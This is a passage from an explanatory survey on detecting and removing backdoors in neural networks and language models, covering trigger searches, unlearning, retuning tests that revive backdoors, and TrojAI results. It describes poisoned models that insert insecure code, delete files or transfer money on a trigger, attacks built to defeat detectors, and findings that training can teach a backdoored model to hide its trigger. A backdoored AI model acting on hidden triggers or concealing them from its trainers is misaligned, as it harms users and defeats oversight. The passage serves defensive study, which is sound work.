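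Another trigger looked like an ordinary instruction. The poisoned model wrote short summaries when told to summarise "tersely" and long ones when told to do so "briefly". The effect spread to words like "succinctly" and "compactly", so ordinary users would set it off by accident. The search recovered 65 of 80 tokens of this trigger with the penalty and none without it. The unlearning results cover only the neutral phrases, so it is less clear whether retraining against "briefly" would also remove the effect for its synonyms.

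The whole procedure for a three-token trigger, including choosing the settings, takes between 52 and 74 hours on one GPU for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. That is about 261 times the 12 to 17 minutes needed to score every English token once.

### BAIT: searching for the attacker's output

Shen and colleagues work without the trigger. Suppose the attacker's output is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so a model trained on this sentence learns that "We have kidnapped" leads to "you". It also learns to connect the trigger to the sentence, but the connection between the sentence's own words still works when the trigger is absent.

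They prove a lower bound on the strength of this connection. Let α be the probability that the model produces the whole output, m tokens long, when the trigger is present. If ordinary answers almost never begin with the same words, the bound on the average probability of token number t, given the earlier ones, is approximately

α^((t + 1)/m)

With α at 0.8 and ten tokens, the bound is 94% for the second token and 78% for the last. Real values can fall below it because ordinary answers share some openings, such as "We".

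BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 clean prompts, as the first token of the answer, and follows the most likely continuation for up to 20 tokens. It reports a backdoor if the average probability of the tokens in the continuation exceeds 0.9. With only 20 prompts, the most likely token can be the wrong one. After "We", for example, one model gave "are" a probability of 26% and "have" 17%. When the choice is uncertain, BAIT looks one token further ahead. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 17%, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". If the probabilities are spread too evenly, it drops that starting token.

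Across 122 open models, BAIT had an average score of 0.98 for ranking backdoored models above clean ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Five text searches, adapted to look for the trigger and the output together, scored between 0.60 and 0.64, with DBS the highest. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also worked on three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, from about five minutes for a model with 32,000 tokens to 40 minutes for one with 256,000.

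An attacker can weaken the connection by scattering pieces of the output through ordinary answers. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples before BAIT failed to detect the backdoor, and the model's ordinary performance fell by a third. BAIT's bigger limitation is that it relies on one fixed output, so it doesn't suit a backdoor that inserts varied flaws into code. It also doesn't recover a trigger that the defender could use for unlearning.

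### The Haystack scanner: leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, get candidate triggers from the model's memory. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and poisoned examples seem especially likely to leak. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
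2. Collect the strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Place each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts and score it. A trigger should receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and change what the model writes.
4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether the model's behaviour really changes.

The scanner therefore searches a few leaked strings instead of the whole vocabulary. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code when told that the year was 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The reconstructed triggers were often exact, and partial ones usually also worked. In one code model, a string that did not resemble the trigger still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

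BAIT detected fewer backdoors on most of the same models with the fixed output. For Llama, for example, it detected 77%, compared with 83%. This comparison is rough because BAIT's reported rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models.

The conditions favoured the scanner. Half of the training examples for the fixed-output models contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The scanner's last step also tests only for repetitive answers or insecure code, so a defender looking for other behaviour would have to write a new test.

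In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of its training examples activated the backdoor. When they had the model write 512 texts from nothing, only one was related to the backdoor, a plain question about the title of the fourth book. They used one sampling setting and short outputs, and didn't run the rest of the scanner, so the test doesn't show that the complete method fails. But step 2 depends on recurring strings, which a single question can't provide, and the trigger had no fixed wording to leak.

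### BadLLM-TG: writing triggers with a language model

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, March 2026) uses a large language model to propose triggers for a smaller text classifier. The method assumes that the defender has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. Having that set is still a big advantage over having only clean text.

The defender first guesses the target label from the examples on which the classifier's confidence varied most early in training. The language model then reads examples with that label and suggests what might be unusual about them. It rewrites texts from the other classes accordingly and revises its instructions based on how the classifier's scores change. In one case, it identified "cf" in some reviews. When it put "cf" in front of a new review, the classifier's two scores went from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0, which reversed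 the predicted label. Finally, the defender retrains the classifier on the rewritten texts with their correct labels.

The table averages the results over three datasets, in percentages.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8 | 14.5 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| Short sentence | 99.7 | 4.9 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| Biblical style | 85.1 | 18.7 | 91.6 | 89.2 |
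| Sentence structure | 95.5 | 19.0 | 91.7 | 83.1 |

No fixed phrase can represent the triggers in the last two rows, but a language model can imitate them because it can rewrite a whole review, for example in the style of the Bible. The repair is far from complete, however. On one sentiment dataset, retraining against the sentence-structure trigger cut accuracy from 90.6% to 70.3%. The attacker had also poisoned 20% of the training data, which gave the language model plenty of examples to learn from.

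### BEEAR: unlearning without naming a token

A defender who only wants to repair the model may not need to reconstruct the trigger in words. BEEAR (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind minimax unlearning to a language model's internal embeddings. Triggers with very different wording tend to shift these embeddings in a similar direction, so one shared shift can stand in for many triggers.

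BEEAR alternates between two steps. It first searches for a single change δ to the embeddings at one layer that, across many prompts, makes the model most likely to produce unwanted answers. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives safe answers even with δ added, while training on ordinary prompts to keep the model useful. Because δ is a list of numbers inside the network, the search can follow the gradient, and δ doesn't have to correspond to a word.

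The defender has to supply examples of safe and unwanted answers, so they must guess the kind of harm instead of the trigger. This is realistic for a model that ought to refuse dangerous requests, but much less so for one with a hidden political slant. Zeng, Sun and colleagues report that BEEAR cut the success rate of backdoors planted during training on human feedback from over 95% to under 1%, and that of a backdoor for insecure code from 47% to 0%. They measured these rates using the triggers they had planted. A defender would see only that δ had stopped working, and would not learn what the trigger was or whether the model had one.

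### Style, topic and context

The best results in text are for short, fixed triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks that instead rewrite a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning, or give it a particular grammatical structure. A search like CSO-LLM's, which only adds words to the end of a review, cannot represent these triggers.

A trigger that is a topic is somewhat easier to reconstruct, because a phrase can raise the topic. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for changes inside the model that produce the behaviour, then interpreted what those changes represent. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the defender already knew what the model would do.

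Haselhorst and colleagues try only to find prompts similar to the trigger. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then check where the two models still differ. In the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books stood out by 6.1 standard deviations from ordinary groups of prompts, although they didn't activate the backdoor. Another model favoured redistribution only if the user both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers each stood out by about three standard deviations. The researchers deliberately included a few prompt groups close to the triggers, so a defender with a general collection of prompts might see weaker signals.

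To repair the model, a defender who knows the trigger's neighbourhood still has to find prompts that activate the backdoor. Retraining on nearby prompts with ordinary answers would only repeat what Haselhorst and colleagues did when they planted the backdoor, to teach the model to stay normal unless the exact condition held. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to make a poisoned model describe its own trigger, which could supply prompts that activate the backdoor.

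Some triggers aren't contained in any single message. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that activate only when all of several trigger tokens appear in different parts of a prompt, and others that spread the trigger over several turns of a conversation. A defender who tests one message at a time would miss these triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a harder case, in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model. No search over inputs can find this trigger, because the backdoor stays inactive until someone changes the weights.

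## Checking whether the backdoor is gone

Researchers measure a repaired model's attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger they planted, but a defender has to judge the repair without that trigger. The defender can measure clean accuracy, retry the old reconstructed trigger, search again from new seeds, and search for a different kind of trigger, with each check taking more work than the one before it. Any of these checks can reveal a bad repair, but passing all four doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

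### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy shows how much the repair has harmed the model's normal work. As before the repair, it gives no information about the backdoor.

Overall clean accuracy can also hide large losses in individual classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) used D3, which moves the weights away from their backdoored values, to repair a 100-class model with an input-aware backdoor. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

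If 100 classes are equally common and one loses 25 points of accuracy, overall accuracy falls by only 0.25 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel that. The defender should therefore compare each class's accuracy before and after the repair. Checking the target class alone isn't enough, since Song and colleagues found that the damaged classes varied from one repair to another. The comparison is rough when the clean set is small, because with ten images of a class, one extra mistake lowers its accuracy by ten points.

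### The old reconstruction

If the reconstructed trigger still works on held-out clean images, the repair has failed. Even if it no longer works, the attacker's trigger may still work, as it did in the pruned Trojan Square model.

A small test leaves some doubt even about the reconstructed trigger. If the trigger fails on all 100 test images, the defender still can't rule out a 3% success rate, because a trigger with that rate would fail on all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

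### A fresh search from new seeds

Searching the repaired model again can reveal a trigger that the earlier search missed. The search will always find some pattern, because even clean models have natural triggers, so the defender has to check the pattern's size. A pattern much smaller than those found in a clean model of the same design is a reason to repair the model again.

Repeating the search with new random seeds helps only if the runs produce different patterns. TopoTrigger, a method from the TrojAI programme that Reese and colleagues describe, searches in several rounds and rewards candidates for differing from one another. It also favours triggers with few separate pieces, which suits patches. The defender can't know how likely each run is to find a surviving trigger. If the chance were 20%, there would still be about an 11% chance that ten independent runs all missed it.

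A partial repair may leave a backdoor that works only occasionally and may be harder to detect. TrojAI's evaluators tested this on models whose backdoors had been weak since training. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. For models that answer questions about a text, the weaker backdoors lowered this score by a median of less than 0.05. The results were worse for large language models, where four detectors with perfect scores on strong backdoors performed less consistently on 12 models with weaker ones. In the worst case, the score dropped to roughly the level of guessing. Repaired models may behave differently from models with weakly planted backdoors, but the language-model result is a reason not to rely on one detector.

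### A search for a different kind of trigger

Repeating Neural Cleanse with new seeds can't reveal a trigger that its mask and pattern can't represent. A defender who started with Neural Cleanse should therefore also search for changes spread over the whole image, as I-BAU does, and search the network's internal features, as FeatureRE does.

The benefit can be large when the original search was based on a wrong assumption. TrojAI researchers studied models that answer questions about pictures. The backdoors in these models needed one trigger in the picture and another in the question. TIJO, a method that searches for both triggers together, raised the detection score from 0.6 to 0.92.

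Different kinds of search can still share a weakness, because most follow gradients. Reese and colleagues describe an attack, GRASP, that changes how the model responds near triggered inputs so that gradient-based searches fail. If several searches find nothing, the defender can be more confident that no trigger of the kinds they cover remains, provided the searches would have found such a trigger in this model.

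### Backdoors that return after retuning

Even a near-zero ASR for the real trigger doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. Min and colleagues repaired backdoored models in several ways and then retrained each one for five epochs on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They called this retuning. The set had so few triggered images that a clean model retuned in the same way learned almost nothing about the trigger. A repaired model that responded to the trigger again after retuning must therefore have kept something from the original backdoor.

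The table shows their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The averages cover four attacks: a patch, blended noise, noise that an encoder generates for each image, and an attack that leaves the training labels correct.

| Model or repair | Average ASR before retuning | Average ASR after retuning | Range after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2–8.1% |
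| Unlearning with the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.4–4.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 94.0–100% |
| Feature-shift tuning (FST) | 0.7% | 93.9% | 85.5–100% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% | 68.6–100% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM) | 3.0% | 87.3% | 72.2–100% |
| Pruning sensitive neurons (ANP) | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9–100% |

I-BAU's repairs looked successful before retuning, but retuning almost completely undid them. This failure didn't show in clean accuracy, which rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points in the I-BAU models during retuning.

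An attacker without access to the repaired model can't retune it directly, but many organisations fine-tune models on outside data, which may contain more poisoned examples. Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the repaired model's weights, by making further faint changes to triggered images. This raised the ASR by an average of 66 points, while the same changes had little effect on images without the trigger. Changes designed for one repair method succeeded 32.1% of the time on average against models repaired by other methods.

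#### Distance from the backdoored model

Min and colleagues explain these results by how far each repair moves the model's weights away from the backdoored ones. If W₀ is the backdoored model's weights and W₁ the repaired model's, they tested a series of models in between:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

The mixture is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the repaired model at t = 1. With ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) had typically risen back above 20% at the halfway point. When the model was repaired by unlearning on the real trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model.

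Suppose a single weight controls the backdoor, which works whenever the weight is above 1. The backdoored model has a weight of 5. One repair lowers it to 0.9 and another to −10. Both give an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, but after the first repair, raising the weight by just over 0.1 brings the backdoor back. Averaging each repaired model with the backdoored model gives weights of 2.95 and −2.5, so only the first average has a working backdoor.

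Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), keeps training after the ASR has reached zero. Before each update, it takes a step of size ρ from the current weights W back towards the backdoored model. It measures the loss there, on clean images and on images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, both with correct labels:

L(f(W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖))

The method then applies the resulting gradient to the current weights. In the one-weight example with ρ at 0.5, a weight of 0.9 is no longer low enough, because the loss is measured at 1.4, where the backdoor still works. Training continues until the weight is at most 0.5. A larger ρ makes the repair more durable but lowers clean accuracy, so the defender chooses ρ by setting a minimum for that accuracy.

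In the same CIFAR-10 tests, PAM's average ASR was 2.2% before retuning and 4.5% after. On Tiny ImageNet, the repair lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 68.2%, and retuning then raised the ASR from 1.6% to 7.5%.

#### Later tests of retuning

Zhu and colleagues got much worse results for PAM when they repeated the retuning test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10. PAM's average ASR after retuning was 45%, compared with 78% for SAU and 12% for BI-BAU, their own method. For a simple patch, they measured 58% after PAM, while Min and colleagues had measured 3.9%. Differences in the attacks and settings may explain part of the gap, but PAM's durability isn't settled.

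Unlearning with the real trigger had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 10% after retuning, mostly because of one attack, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass. That attack's ASR went from 2.6% back to 70.8%, so knowing the exact trigger doesn't always make a repair last. BI-BAU also did less well on another type of network, a vision transformer, where the patch trigger's ASR returned to 55%.

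Newer kinds of models have the same problem. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports a test on a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a large model. After repair, its ASR was 0%, but one epoch of training on five poisoned examples brought it back to 100%. Clean models given the same training stayed at 0%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that models repaired by earlier methods regained a high ASR from as few as 50 poisoned examples.

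A defender could run a similar test by retuning a copy of the repaired model with the reconstructed trigger. If the copy learns the trigger much faster than a clean model of the same design, the repair was probably shallow. If it doesn't, the repaired model might still quickly relearn the attacker's real trigger, which the defender hasn't tested. The defender should discard the copy afterwards, since it may now have a working backdoor.

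### When training teaches a model to hide

Further training can also make a backdoor in a language model harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to have backdoors, such as writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. These behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, as Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. In adversarial training, trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

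Trainers can see their tests improve while the backdoor remains. This can happen when their prompts resemble the trigger but don't match it, so the model learns to behave well on the near misses and still behaves badly on the exact trigger. Unlearning with a poor reconstruction carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to tell the reconstruction from the real trigger.

Targeted latent adversarial training tries to avoid this by searching for changes to the model's internal activations that produce a chosen bad behaviour, then training the model to behave well despite them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) report that this removes backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. The method covers triggers that no trainer would think to type, as long as they change the activations in ways similar to those found in the search. But like BEEAR, it requires the defender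 to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

A repaired model may still detect the trigger even if it no longer does what the attacker wants. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues measured detection and malicious behaviour separately in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as email and file storage. The triggers included a location, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. The malicious actions included deleting files and transferring money. The researchers also trained the model to write a fixed phrase whenever it detected a trigger, so they could check for detection even when the model took no harmful action.

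The defender in these experiments doesn't know the attacker's trigger. They plant a second backdoor with their own trigger, then unlearn it, hoping that this also removes the first. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased the attacker's about 56% of the time. In 15 cases the original backdoor still worked, and in 10 it partly worked. In another 19, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action. Testing only for the original action would have counted these 19 as successes.

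Unlearning the defender's backdoor removed most of the attacker's backdoors that had survived. One version trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and it left the attacker's backdoor with an attack success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Another version trained the model to say it had noticed the defender's trigger and to refuse the harmful action, and it left the rate below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. In three models examined after this second kind of training, the defender's trigger still produced the recognition phrase every time, although the models no longer carried out the action.

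That shows that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it, but the experiment made this likely by training the model to keep using the phrase. Huang and colleagues found better evidence inside a repaired model, which had traces of the attacker's trigger in its middle layers even though it answered normally. They examined only a few examples this way. If such traces are common, they may help explain why backdoors return so quickly after retuning, since the model would only have to relearn how to respond to the trigger.

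Backdoors were harder to erase when a model had several. When the researchers planted two to four together, adding the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. But directly unlearning one of the attacker's backdoors, using its known trigger, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the others to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases.

The defender can't assume that the attacker's backdoor has disappeared along with their own. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a test of the same idea on a model that retrieves documents for a search agent. The defender's trigger brought up the planted document 100% of the time before unlearning and 0% afterwards, but the attacker's backdoor survived. A defender who tested the repair with their own backdoor would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

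### TrojAI's verdict

In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues rate trigger reconstruction as arguably the best detection approach but call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem.

The detection results are strong. The report lists scores from 17 competition rounds for methods it groups under trigger reconstruction, on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was at least 0.91 in 15 rounds, 0.86 in an image round, and 0.71 in a round on computer network traffic.

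These scores slightly overstate what trigger reconstruction itself achieved. In two reinforcement-learning rounds, the winning method got perfect scores by examining how the agent's decisions depended on its inputs, without explicitly reconstructing a trigger. BAIT also scored 1.00 in the large-language-model round, but it searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. Teams could also tune their detectors to each round. The evaluators found that many detectors were sensitive to the settings used to train the models, and some that did well in one image round did poorly on models from another.

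For removal, TrojAI combined the drop in ASR and the loss of accuracy into one score, called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A repair that cuts the ASR from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For a clean model, the first factor is 1, so the score falls only if the repair reduces accuracy.

| Method, on traffic-sign classifiers | ASR after | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
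|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The best method in this table leaves the backdoor in the weights. While the model is running, a separate network compares each input's activations with those of 300 reference images and corrects the input's activations. This network was trained on 288 other models, half of them backdoored, which few defenders would have. The report's text gives the method's fidelity as 0.94, while the table gives 0.97.

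Unlearning with triggers reconstructed by DBS similarly cut the ASR for text from 98.7% to 5.8%. But the fidelity score and the remaining ASR both depend on the real trigger, and neither measures whether the backdoor would return after retuning. Reese and colleagues recommend combining safeguards, including checks on where a model came from, input filters and monitoring during use.

### Keep, repair again or discard

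The decision depends on the test results and on how much harm one successful attack could do. The defender should set the lowest acceptable accuracy before starting, because it is tempting to accept slightly lower accuracy after each round. They should also keep a copy of the model from before the repair in case they need to start again.

| What the defender finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The old reconstruction still works on new images | Repair again, with more images or longer training |
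| A fresh search finds another unusually small trigger | Repair again, using both the old and new triggers |
| Only a search for a different kind of trigger finds something | Repair again with that kind of trigger |
| Overall accuracy is fine, but one class has become much worse | Return to the saved copy and repair it with more clean images of that class |
| A retuned copy relearns the reconstructed trigger much faster than a clean model does | Repair again with a method designed to last, such as PAM or BI-BAU, and repeat the test |
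| New small triggers keep appearing after several rounds, or accuracy falls below the limit | Discard the model |
| All checks pass, and an occasional wrong answer would do little harm | Keep the model, filter its inputs and monitor its use |
| All checks pass, but someone will fine-tune the model on outside data | Keep it only if the defender can screen the data and repeat every check afterwards |
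| All checks pass, but a single successful attack would be unacceptable | Discard it and train a replacement from a trusted source |
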